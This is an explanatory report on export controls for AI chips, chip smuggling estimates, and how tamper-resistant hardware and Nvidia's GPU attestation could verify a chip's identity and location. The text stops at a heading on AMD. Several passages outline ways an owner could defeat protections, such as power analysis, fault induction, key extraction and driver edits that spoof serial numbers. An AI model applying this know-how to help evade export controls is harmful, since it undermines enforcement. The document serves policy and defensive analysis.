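# Tamper-resistant and tamper-evident hardware for export-controlled AI chips, and the role of trusted platform modules

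## Why does it matter whether an exported AI chip can be tampered with?

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) that works alongside others in a data-centre server. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful of these chips to China and some other countries. Smugglers get around the rule, and once a chip is abroad, neither its maker nor the government can reliably find out where it went. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed that the chip itself supply some of the evidence, for instance by answering a challenge in a way that shows roughly where it is. Some proposals would also have the chip stop working outside the terms of its licence.

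All of these ideas face the same obstacle, which is that the buyer controls the building where the chip sits and may be the smuggler. Someone with tools, time and a few spare chips can try to tamper with the chip by reading out its secret keys, replacing its built-in software, or making one machine pass for another. How far a chip's evidence can be trusted depends on how much money and effort tampering takes and whether anyone would notice it afterwards.

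### Which chips need a licence

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), built on an initial rule that BIS released on 7 October 2022. The two entries that matter most on the US control list are 3A090, which covers the chips, and 4A090, which covers computers and assemblies that contain them, so a buyer cannot avoid the rule by ordering a finished server. The main test is a measure of speed called "total processing performance", which BIS calculates by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the bit length of each operation. Since 2023, a data-centre chip has fallen under the strictest part of 3A090 at a score of 4,800, with a further test for smaller, denser chips. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, scores about 15,800.

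Controlled chips can still be exported legally if BIS grants a licence. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that about 40,000 Nvidia H200 chips have entered mainland China since the US government allowed those sales in December 2025.

Suppose a reseller sells a server with eight H100 GPUs to a cloud company in Singapore. Before 19 November, the sale needed a licence only if the buyer or its parent had its headquarters in a restricted country. Since then, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion in these countries, where diversion means the movement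 of a lawfully exported chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid.

The same rule also covers customers who use the chips remotely. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The Singapore server has about 127,000 points, so it would take 95 such servers to exceed the threshold.

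### How the seller loses sight of a chip

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories abroad make them, and Nvidia often does not sell them directly to the eventual user. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller first, and that each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. Nvidia may know the server manufacturer well but know very little about a later buyer, such as a cloud company in Singapore.

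A common smuggling method is simple. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, who studies the governance of computing power at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a shell company or distributor that imports GPUs legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them and ships them on to China, after which the shell company disappears. BIS can send inspectors. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, calls on-site inspection effective but labour-intensive, and says the bureau has a relatively small budget and outdated technology.

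Inspectors can also be fooled, if American prosecutors are right about their largest case. In March 2026 they charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that went to an intermediary. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, though it also alleges that most of the servers ended up there.

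According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), prosecutors say that inspectors saw nonworking dummy servers after the real ones had left for China. They also cite a December 2025 recording in which Sun and others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection. A secret key inside the silicon is much harder to move than a sticker, which is a large part of the case for checking the chip itself rather than its packaging.

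Even an honest count of exported chips can end in a dispute that outsiders have no means of settling. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of them. Grunewald reports that Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and that Megaspeed denies any smuggling.

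Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, but on 3 December 2026 he told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he pointed to Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's new technology for detecting smuggling, but added that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

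### How many chips go astray

Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a similar median of 466,000 chips, with a 90% range from 211,000 to 1.09 million. Because the chips differ in power, it also converts them into H100-equivalents. The median is then 660,000, about a third of all the AI computing power in China, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

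The range is wide because of how Epoch AI estimated the total. It used two methods. In the first, it added up the publicly alleged export cases, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, allowed for allegations that might prove false, and scaled the result up to include undetected smuggling. This last step is close to guesswork. Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of diversion is detected, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. In the second, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles. The two medians, about 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close.

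The median is uncertain. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in the listed cases, and Nvidia now says it has found nearly all of the Megaspeed chips. Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of those chips had been smuggled. Earlier estimates from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk are similar, but they are not independent support, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled its market-side calculation on CNAS's.

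Customs records provide separate evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the gap as a sign of large-scale smuggling. Shipments explicitly identified in documents add up to far less. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth about $13.4 million, but says her findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The number of diverted chips is probably on the order of hundreds of thousands, but a more exact estimate depends on how much smuggling has gone undetected.

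### Showing where a chip is, and limiting what it does

Proposals to use the hardware to enforce export controls fall into two groups, location controls and usage controls, which public debate often conflates. A location control is any technical or physical measure that shows where a chip is after export. In ping-based location verification, for example, a trusted server measures how long a chip takes to answer a challenge, which puts an upper bound on the chip's distance from the server. A usage control is a function in or beside the chip that limits what it can do unless stated conditions are met. With geofencing, for example, the eight GPUs in Singapore would slow down or stop if they lacked recent proof that they were still in an approved country.

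If the owner defeats a location control, the government misses an investigative lead. If the owner defeats a usage control, a smuggled chip runs at full speed. A usage control that activates by mistake may shut down an honest customer's data centre. Customers abroad have reason to worry about such mistakes, and Nvidia has publicly rejected "kill switches". The Chip Security Act, a proposed US law, concerns location. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, quotes a clause under which nothing in the bill may be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing.

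A chip's location doesn't establish who controls it or what it is used for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a GPU in a Singapore server could be running cloud services for an American company or could belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This is a fair objection to relying on location alone, but a weaker argument against checking location at all, because moving a server to Shenzhen is a violation whoever rents it. Avellar separates checks on where a chip is, who has it and what it does.

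### The owner may be the opponent

Bank cards and phones also hold secret keys, and engineers have decades of experience in protecting them. But the owner of a bank card normally wants the protection to work, and if the card is stolen, asks the bank to cancel it. The holder of an export-controlled chip may want its protection to fail, and would then have no reason to report an attack. Such an attacker owns the server lawfully, can keep it in a private laboratory for months, and can ruin one of its eight GPUs to learn how to open the other seven.

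Smugglers could also afford to pay for tampering. One case on Epoch AI's list involved 10,000 H100s worth about $250 million, or $25,000 each, which puts the GPUs in the Singapore server at around $200,000. Epoch AI notes that smuggled hardware may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. That would leave a margin of $100,000 to $200,000 per server to cover brokers, freight and any tampering. Spending $1 million to develop a tampering technique would be a poor investment for one server, but spread over a thousand servers it comes to $1,000 each, so it could be worthwhile if repeating the technique costs little.

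### Keys, signatures and firmware

The proposals rest on a handful of standard ideas from cryptography and computer engineering.

A *key pair* consists of two large, mathematically related numbers. The device keeps the *private key* secret, and anyone may have the *public key*. The public key is easy to compute from the private key, but computing the private key from the public key is meant to be infeasible. The device can use its private key to produce a *digital signature* on a message, a number that depends on both the key and the message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the message has changed. In practice, the device signs a *hash* of the message, a short, fixed-length value that changes whenever the message does.

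A valid signature shows that whoever made it had a certain private key, but the person checking it still needs to know whose key that is. A *certificate* is a short statement, signed by the manufacturer, that links a key to its owner, for example by stating that a given public key belongs to the GPU with a given serial number. Someone who trusts the manufacturer's public key can check the certificate and then rely on the GPU's key.

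Recordings are another problem, because a signed answer from last March would still pass the check today. The checking party, or *verifier*, therefore sends a fresh random number, a *nonce*, which the device must include in what it signs. For the fifth GPU in the Singapore server, the exchange would go like this:

1. The verifier picks a random nonce *N* and sends it to the GPU.
2. The GPU signs *N* together with a short report about itself, and returns the report, the signature and its certificate.
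3. The verifier checks the certificate with the manufacturer's public key.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the GPU's public key, and confirms that the signed message contains *N*.

The code that carries out the second step is part of the chip's *firmware*, the low-level software that starts a device and runs its basic functions. An owner who could install altered firmware might have it sign false reports. The usual defence is *secure boot*. When the chip powers on, it first runs a small program that the factory fixed permanently in the silicon. This program checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. Each piece checks the next in the same way until the device is running.

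Nothing checks the first program. It belongs to the *root of trust*, the small part of a device that everyone has to assume works correctly because all the device's other security claims depend on it. The root of trust also includes the public key that the first program uses for its checks and the circuits that guard the GPU's own private key. The first program is permanent, so the manufacturer cannot fix a mistake in it with an update, and an attacker who gets past it can load any firmware.

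When all four steps succeed, the verifier knows that whatever just replied has the fifth GPU's private key, but not that it was the fifth GPU. If the cloud company has extracted the key, it can put the key on an ordinary computer in Singapore and ship the GPU to Shenzhen. The computer will answer every challenge with a genuine certificate, a valid signature and the right nonce, so the verifier will not detect that the GPU has moved.

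## What is the difference between tamper-resistant, tamper-evident and tamper-responsive hardware?

There are three ways to protect a GPU's private key from being copied by the GPU's owner. Tamper-resistant hardware makes the key hard to reach, tamper-evident hardware is designed so that any attempt leaves a mark, and tamper-responsive hardware erases the key when an attempt begins. These protections stop different opponents, and a chip can have any one of them without the others, though policy papers sometimes treat them as one thing.

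### Three separate properties

Tamper-resistant hardware makes physical interference difficult and costly. Tamper-evident hardware keeps traces of interference that an inspector can find later. Tamper-responsive hardware detects interference as it happens and reacts, for example by erasing its keys.

ISO/IEC's *Physical Security Attacks, Mitigation Techniques and Security Requirements* (2015), a specification from two international standards bodies, compares resistance to a bank vault and detection to an alarm system. It defines detection as the device automatically determining that someone has tried to compromise it, and response as the automatic action that follows. A server that senses its lid opening and only records the time has detection without response. ISO's *Secure cryptographic devices (retail)*, a standard for banking devices, uses the same three terms as the writing on AI chips.

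The eight-GPU server in Singapore could have any one of these properties without the other two. Burying each GPU's circuit board in hard resin would make it tamper-resistant, because getting through the resin without ruining the board takes skill and time. But someone who managed it might pour fresh resin afterwards and leave no visible trace. A numbered sticker across the edge of the lid would make the server tamper-evident. Anyone with a knife could get past it in seconds, but the torn sticker would remain. A switch that erases the keys when the lid lifts would make the server tamper-responsive, even though the thin metal lid is easy to open and looks untouched once it is back in place.

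In that last case, the GPU can no longer answer a challenge because its key is missing. This is only weak evidence of tampering, since a GPU that has burnt out or lost its network connection also stops answering.

Some attacks leave no evidence of tampering and trigger no response. ISO/IEC distinguishes invasive attacks, which physically alter the device, from non-invasive ones, which do not. In *differential power analysis*, for example, an attacker records small variations in a device's power consumption while it uses a key, and works out the key from them. Because this leaves the device intact, no seal tears and no lid switch trips. The hardware has to resist the attack instead, using circuits whose power consumption reveals little about the key.

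### Why specialists avoid "tamper-proof"

"Tamper-proof" literally means that nobody can interfere with the device, however much they spend, and no known hardware meets that description. The most ambitious proposal for AI chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which would put an AI chip and a supervising processor in one secure enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) advocates flexHEG but concedes that states can probably break the best enclosures now available.

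*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, objects to treating "tamper-proof" as a yes-or-no property, but it also describes the flexHEG processor as sitting inside a "tamper-proof enclosure". Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure that would resist attack and either show signs of tampering afterwards or disable the chip. When a policy paper calls a mechanism tamper-proof, it usually means some combination of these properties. Readers need to know which combination it is, which attackers it is meant to counter, and what resources those attackers would need to defeat it.

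### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

The best-known scale of physical protection is in FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for *cryptographic modules*, which are devices, or parts of devices, that hold and use keys. The text of the standard, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), takes its technical requirements from the 2012 edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. An accredited laboratory tests the module for its manufacturer, and a joint US-Canadian programme then validates the result. The scale runs from Level 1 to Level 4 and covers 11 areas, including physical security. AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide for the chip maker's customers, explains the physical requirements.

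Level 1 requires almost nothing beyond normal manufacturing. The module needs production-grade components with standard *passivation*, a protective layer of a material such as silicon dioxide. It needs no seals or sensors.

At Level 2 the manufacturer must add tamper evidence, such as a coating or seal that shows damage. The material must also hide the module's inner workings, so that nobody can study them without breaking in. An owner can still open a Level 2 module easily, but doing so leaves visible damage.

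Level 3 adds tamper response. The module needs a strong or hard enclosure, with sensors on any removable covers and doors. When a sensor detects tampering, the module should immediately erase all its unprotected keys and other sensitive data (*zeroisation*). Any openings must keep out probes. Seals need individual numbers, which makes it harder to replace a torn one with a copy. The manufacturer must also either build in protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages or rigorously test the module against them.

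Level 4 extends detection and response to the entire enclosure, so drilling through it at any point should erase the keys. At Level 3, lifting the lid should erase them, but drilling through a side wall might not. A Level 4 module must also have built-in protection against abnormal conditions, because testing under those conditions is no longer sufficient. It must also withstand *fault induction*, in which an attacker deliberately causes an error. For example, a brief, well-timed voltage change can make secure boot accept firmware with an invalid signature.

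Few products reach the top of the scale. Petrie and Aarne counted four in April 2025, sold by IBM and a smaller company, Private Machines. IBM's are *cryptographic coprocessors*, separate processors that hold keys and do cryptographic work for a server. Neither company publishes much about its defences, which Petrie and Aarne attribute to a common reliance on secrecy in hardware security. They know of no public break of the current devices but are unsure how well these would withstand an attack by a state. Researchers once extracted a key from an older model, the IBM 4758, by attacking its software rather than its casing.

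IBM's coprocessors suggest that strong tamper response can work in a commercial product, but they are a poor guide to how well it would work for a GPU. One reason is heat: a single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, which any enclosure would have to let out. The larger reason is that a coprocessor is worth attacking for its keys, so a thief who triggers their erasure is left with a card of little value. A smuggler wants the GPU itself, and after the same erasure an H100 can go on training models unless it needs the erased data to run.

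### What a certificate does not promise

NIST states that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2025), the third edition of the international standard, gives a similar warning. Under both, the organisation using the module is responsible for deciding whether its protection is adequate.

NIST makes a module's operator responsible for ensuring that the module's security satisfies the owner of the information inside. This works for a government agency that protects its own records, but the operator is the wrong organisation to hold that responsibility for an export-controlled chip. In the Singapore case, the operator is the cloud company, which may be the party trying to extract the key. ISO/IEC allows that a well-protected site can reduce the need for protection in the device, perhaps to a simple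 detection mechanism. But the owner of an exported GPU controls the guards and cameras around it, so they do not protect the chip from the owner.

The standard also assumes attackers weaker than a state. NIST names hackers, political activists and economic competitors as examples, and limits the standard to sensitive but unclassified information. Its stated goal is to make any attack cost more than the attacker could gain. That goal also makes sense for AI chips, but FIPS levels don't measure the cost of an attack, so they can't be used to tell whether it would exceed a smuggler's profit.

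A certificate covers only what lies inside a boundary that the manufacturer defines. If Nvidia certified only the small block of a GPU that stores its keys, the certificate would not cover the thousands of arithmetic units around it. AMD also points out that coatings and enclosures are the responsibility of the company that builds its chip into a product. For a GPU, that could be a server manufacturer.

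Certificates also expire in practice. On 21 September 2026, all validations under FIPS 140-2, the version before FIPS 140-3, moved to a historical list that NIST tells agencies not to use for purchasing, according to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*. No existing standard for tamper protection suits AI chips, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first of three flexHEG reports, so a buyer can't simply order a chip certified to a suitable level.

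### Who might tamper, and with what

Since no protection works against everyone, a designer has to decide whom to defend against. Ansari sorts opponents into three tiers by their resources.

Ordinary firms are the weakest attackers. They want to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties, and they mostly attack a chip's logic rather than its silicon. They might install altered firmware where secure boot is weak, or exploit a mistake in the code that checks a licence. In principle, signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can deal with these attacks, and high-end AI chips already have some form of both.

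Well-funded non-state groups can go further, particularly in countries where the authorities leave them alone. They can buy equipment for power analysis and inducing faults with sudden voltage changes. Ansari expects them to attack selected chips rather than work on an industrial scale.

States have laboratories for investigating chip failures, where staff can remove a chip's packaging, place tiny probes on its wiring, and alter single circuits with a focused ion beam, a tool that cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. Ansari argues that doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be impractical even for a state. He thinks a more serious danger is that a state might plant a flaw during design, packaging or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

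Ansari therefore sets a different standard for each opponent. Tampering by firms and private groups only has to cost more than compliance, while tampering by states has to leave evidence that someone can find later. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can't physically stop a country from diverting nuclear material but have a good chance of detecting it.

The flexHEG papers also classify adversaries by whether they mind getting caught. A *covert* adversary cheats only if it can avoid detection, while an *overt* one breaks the rules openly. In Petrie and Aarne's examples, a company that evades domestic regulation is covert and has to limit the secret to a few trusted employees, because anyone who knows might report it. Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, one of the larger known cases, involved dozens of people. A state might use hundreds of people to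 violate a treaty secretly, or thousands of experts to violate it openly.

Both distinctions matter for smuggling, because a smuggler can be covert at one stage and overt at the next. While the server is in Singapore and an inspector might visit, the cloud company has to hide any tampering. Once the GPUs reach Shenzhen, their new holder has no reason to care about a torn seal. The attacker's resources may also grow, from those of a shell company to those of a large AI developer or even a state laboratory. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) list diverting devices and then tampering with them in a hidden data centre separately from secret tampering at a known site. They also warn that commercial security designs usually assume weaker opponents than these, and that physical defences are much harder to verify formally than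 a chip's logic.

It is unsettled whether physical attacks would stay small in scale. Petrie and Aarne are less confident of this than Ansari, and imagine a state setting up a systematic process for disabling the protection on many chips. Neither paper gives a cost per chip, which Petrie and Aarne call difficult to estimate. The resale margins estimated earlier are $12,500 to $25,000 per GPU. If a practised laboratory could defeat the protection for, say, $3,000 a chip, resale would still be profitable and the protection would not be much of a deterrent.

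### Which property for which purpose

Petrie and Aarne mainly distinguish between evidence about past use and promises about future use. Tamper evidence is enough for evidence about past use, provided nobody could tamper with many devices unnoticed. Promises about future use require an enclosure that can permanently disable the chip before an attacker gets around the controls. Location reports complicate this distinction a little because inspectors will never examine many of the chips that send them.

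| Purpose | What the opponent has to do | Property that matters most | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location report, with later inspection | Copy the key or alter the chip without leaving a trace | Tamper evidence | An inspector who examines the right chip |
| Location report, without inspection | Copy the key and keep answering challenges | Tamper resistance, preferably with key erasure | A high cost for extracting each key |
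| Usage lock | Make the chip run without permission | Tamper response that disables the chip, with enough resistance to give it time | Power for the sensors and very few false alarms |

If a chip only has to report its location, its tamper response can simply erase the key that signs the reports. The chip can no longer sign reports but otherwise keeps working, so after a false alarm an honest owner faces only some paperwork and perhaps a visit from the manufacturer. A usage lock needs a harsher response. The first flexHEG report suggests erasing data that the chip needs in order to start, which would "brick" it, as a precaution against a foreign government seizing the chips. This protection is weaker if many chips need the same data. Petrie and Aarne warn that attackers might need to obtain a chip's firmware only once to revive all their devices, and that a single employee of the manufacturer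 could leak it. Their more drastic options include applying a destructive voltage to the chip or permanently altering tiny built-in switches throughout it.

### Evidence needs an inspector

A torn seal is useful only if someone inspects it. Seals could have exposed the dummy servers alleged in the Super Micro case only if inspectors had a record of every server's seal and checked each machine against it. An owner can also claim that a missing chip broke or got lost. Petrie and Aarne expect this excuse to work for small numbers of chips but not large ones. And a company that has smuggled GPUs into Shenzhen is unlikely to let inspectors see them.

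As a partial substitute, each chip could send a frequent "all OK" signal that stops if the chip detects tampering. Petrie and Aarne propose this mainly so that nobody keeps trusting a chip that an attacker has opened. The manufacturer can notice a problem remotely, but someone still has to find out whether the signal stopped because of tampering, a power cut or a broken cable.

Tamper evidence also reveals tampering only after it has happened. This delay is tolerable for a location control, since an investigator who finds a GPU missing from its seal in March can still ask where it went in January. Discovery may come too late for a usage control, because the forbidden training run could already be over.

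### Response needs power and can destroy an honest owner's chip

Tamper-responsive hardware works without an inspector, but its sensors need electricity, so the obvious attack is to unplug the server. Designers therefore add a battery, and must decide what the chip does when the battery runs down. If the chip disables itself, a GPU that spends too long in a distributor's warehouse will be ruined before anyone has used it. If it doesn't, an attacker can wait for the battery to run down and then tamper with the chip without triggering a response.

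Petrie and Aarne describe a design that needs no battery. It derives a key from the physical properties of the enclosure, so damaging the enclosure destroys the key. The design relies on a physically unclonable function, a circuit or material whose random manufacturing variation produces a value specific to one device. Deriving the key may take seconds, while active sensors respond in closer to a millisecond, so the design may be too slow against some attacks.

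False alarms are the other problem. Sensors may have to monitor unusual voltages, temperatures and rates of temperature change to catch sophisticated attacks, but a power fault or a failed cooling pump can produce all of these without any tampering. Petrie and Aarne say that false positives should be rare, without giving a number. Suppose each GPU disabled itself by mistake once in a thousand years of operation. A cluster of 16,000 GPUs, the number that Meta used to train its Llama 3 model, would then lose about 16 a year, worth $400,000 at $25,000 each. A badly designed sensor that reacted to the same cooling failure in every server could destroy far more at once.

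A destructive response is also hard to test, because a full test ruins the chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest that testers randomly sample finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, and try to trigger the mechanism. If the sampling rate is *p* and *n* devices are faulty or sabotaged, the chance of sampling at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of one in a thousand, that chance is 63% for 1,000 bad devices and under 10% for 100.

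## How does an AI chip prove which chip it is?

A data-centre GPU has a serial number on its label, and its owner can also display an identifying number on screen. Neither number is good evidence if the owner wants to mislead someone. Labels can be removed, as the hair dryer in the Super Micro case suggests. The on-screen number comes through the *driver*, the software that the server's main processor (CPU) uses to control the GPU, and the owner controls the machine that the driver runs on.

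Nvidia has published the source code for part of its driver. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) added code to it to trace how an H100 starts up, as described in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The cloud company with the eight-GPU server in Singapore could change a few lines of the driver so that another GPU appears under the fifth GPU's number.

Mobile phones also have an identifying number that can be faked. A network can refuse a phone whose number, called the IMEI, is on a list of stolen devices. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives this as an everyday example of checking a device remotely, and notes that the phone encrypts its IMEI before sending it. Encryption hides the number in transit, but it doesn't stop a thief from programming a different number into the phone. The phone's SIM card offers better proof because it holds a secret key. The network tests the card with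 a fresh challenge that only a holder of the key can answer. An AI chip can prove its identity in much the same way.

### From a secret key to a chain of certificates

Signing a verifier's nonce identifies a chip only if no other chip has the same private key. The manufacturer can generate the key on a factory computer and write it into the chip, or the chip can generate the key itself and give the factory only the matching public key. The first way is simpler, but a copy of the private key exists outside the chip at least briefly, and a dishonest employee or a hacker could steal it.

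The factory is also the right place to issue the certificate, because an engineer there can see that the public key came from a real GPU on the production line. Once the GPU is in Singapore, someone requesting a certificate over the internet might have only a laptop.

Manufacturers usually use a chain of certificates, because signing every certificate with one master key would mean keeping that key online in every factory. In the chain Nvidia describes for a component of its GB200 network switches, a root authority certifies a product authority, which certifies an authority for each factory, which certifies the individual devices. A verifier needs to trust only the root. If someone steals one factory's signing key, Nvidia can withdraw that factory's certificate and leave the others alone, though every genuine device below it then needs a new certificate.

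Withdrawing a certificate before it expires is called *revocation*. A revoked certificate looks the same as it did before, so the verifier has to check its status with the issuer. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes an online service that reports the current status of device identity certificates. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a guide to the results of its attestation checks, the possible statuses are "good", "revoked" and "unknown". The verifier includes a nonce in this request too, so that the owner of a revoked GPU can't replay an old "good" response.

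Revocation matters more for GPUs than for websites, whose certificates expire within months. In a sample result published by Intel (2026) for two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, the certificate chain for the GPU's own key expires on 31 December 9999. A stolen key would therefore stay valid until Nvidia learned of the theft and revoked the certificate.

Revoking a certificate also doesn't switch the GPU off. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that users stop using and replace any GPU with a revoked certificate. An honest customer would probably follow that advice, but a smuggler who only wants to train models can ignore it.

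### How Nvidia's version works

Nvidia developed GPU attestation for *confidential computing*, which lets a customer rent a GPU without showing its data to the cloud provider. The customer's programs run in a *confidential virtual machine*, a protected part of the server that even the server's administrator can't read, and data stays encrypted on its way to the GPU. Before sending any secrets, the customer's software must check that it is communicating with a genuine GPU and not a program the provider wrote to imitate one.

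Nvidia's design is closer to the export-control problem than bank cards are, because it already treats the server's owner as a possible opponent. It covers owners who replace the GPU's firmware, intercept its communications or pull it out of the server. But Nvidia's own description of the system, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", which are the main concern when a smuggler has a laboratory.

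During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique *Device Identity Key* into the GPU's silicon. The GPU signs its reports with a different key, the *Attestation Key*. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives this second key pair at start-up by combining a secret from its fuses with hashes of its firmware, then uses the Device Identity Key to sign a certificate for the new public key. Different firmware therefore produces a different Attestation Key, so altered firmware can't simply keep using the approved version's key.

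If the verifier wants to check the fifth GPU in Singapore, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The verifier collects five certificates. Those for the Attestation Key and the Device Identity Key come from the GPU, and the three above them from the driver. The verifier throws away the driver's copy of the root certificate and uses its own, since an owner who controls the driver could supply a false root.
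2. It checks the signatures along the chain and asks Nvidia's online service whether any of the certificates has been revoked.
3. It asks the GPU for a report that includes a fresh nonce, and checks the nonce and the signature.
4. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of something that the GPU has measured, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. It also identifies the versions of the firmware and driver. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed lists of correct hashes for those versions, called *Reference Integrity Manifests*.
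5. It compares the hashes. If one doesn't match, the GPU is not in the expected state.

Gu and colleagues had to piece much of this together from patents, source code and intercepted messages because Nvidia publishes few details. An Nvidia talk and Nvidia's patents name different internal GPU processors as the one that performs attestation. Gu and colleagues consider the difference harmless, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. A government relying on the system would still have to take much of it on trust or get more documentation from Nvidia.

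The measurements also leave out the driver itself, which runs on the CPU. In an exchange on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports loading a modified driver and finding that the GPU still passed. The reply explains that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, along with the GPU's fuses and built-in firmware. So a GPU could still pass while the altered driver displays a false serial number. The false number would not get into the report, however, because the driver can't forge the GPU's signature.

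### Who does the checking

A customer can run these checks on its own server or send the evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), a cloud service. Nvidia says NRAS compares the evidence with its reference values and returns a *token*, a signed statement of the result. Intel's sample token contains an overall verdict and details for each GPU, including an identifying number, the nonce, the firmware version and whether debugging functions are off. Intel's own attestation service passes GPU evidence on to NRAS, and one request to it can cover up to eight GPUs, enough for the whole Singapore server.

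For export controls, the signature on the token is useful because an official doesn't have to take the owner's word that its GPUs passed. The official could choose the nonce, have the owner submit the evidence, and then check Nvidia's signature on the result, but would still depend on Nvidia. Intel also offers a local verifier, which avoids sending the evidence to NRAS but still gets its reference values and revocation answers from Nvidia. Intel warns that the nonce may expire before the check is complete if Nvidia's service is slow or offline, so a missed check could have an innocent cause.

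According to its privacy notice for NRAS, Nvidia collects IP addresses together with each GPU's unique identity. In principle this gives Nvidia a rough record of where attestation requests come from, although an owner can easily route a request through another country. When Intel forwards the evidence, Nvidia presumably sees Intel's address and not the data centre's.

### Which chips can do it

Nvidia added the necessary parts gradually. It says it began authenticating GPU firmware with the V100, from its Volta generation, and added the built-in root of trust and attested start-up with Hopper, the generation of the H100. On Ampere, the generation before Hopper, attestation was "more of a proof-of-concept", according to a reply in *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, another thread on Nvidia's forum.

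| Generation | Example | Attestation that Nvidia documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Proof of concept only |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | In confidential mode, for a single GPU or a full eight-GPU server |
| Blackwell | B200 | In confidential mode, for one to eight GPUs, and through Fleet Intelligence |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin GPU | Through Fleet Intelligence |

Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process for a single GPU as identical on Hopper and Blackwell. The larger difference is whether a GPU can attest outside confidential mode. Nvidia's attestation software supports this for "a supported NVIDIA GPU" without specifying which ones. Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service, works with Hopper but offers attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. This suggests that an H100 can attest only in confidential mode, or at least that Nvidia doesn't support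 attestation outside it.

That would complicate a rule covering chips already sold. Confidential mode needs a CPU with matching security features, and many customers have no other reason to use the mode. The owner can also switch it off. If every H100 had to attest once a week, honest data centre operators would therefore have to change how they run their servers, and some might first need to buy new servers.

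### AMD and other makers

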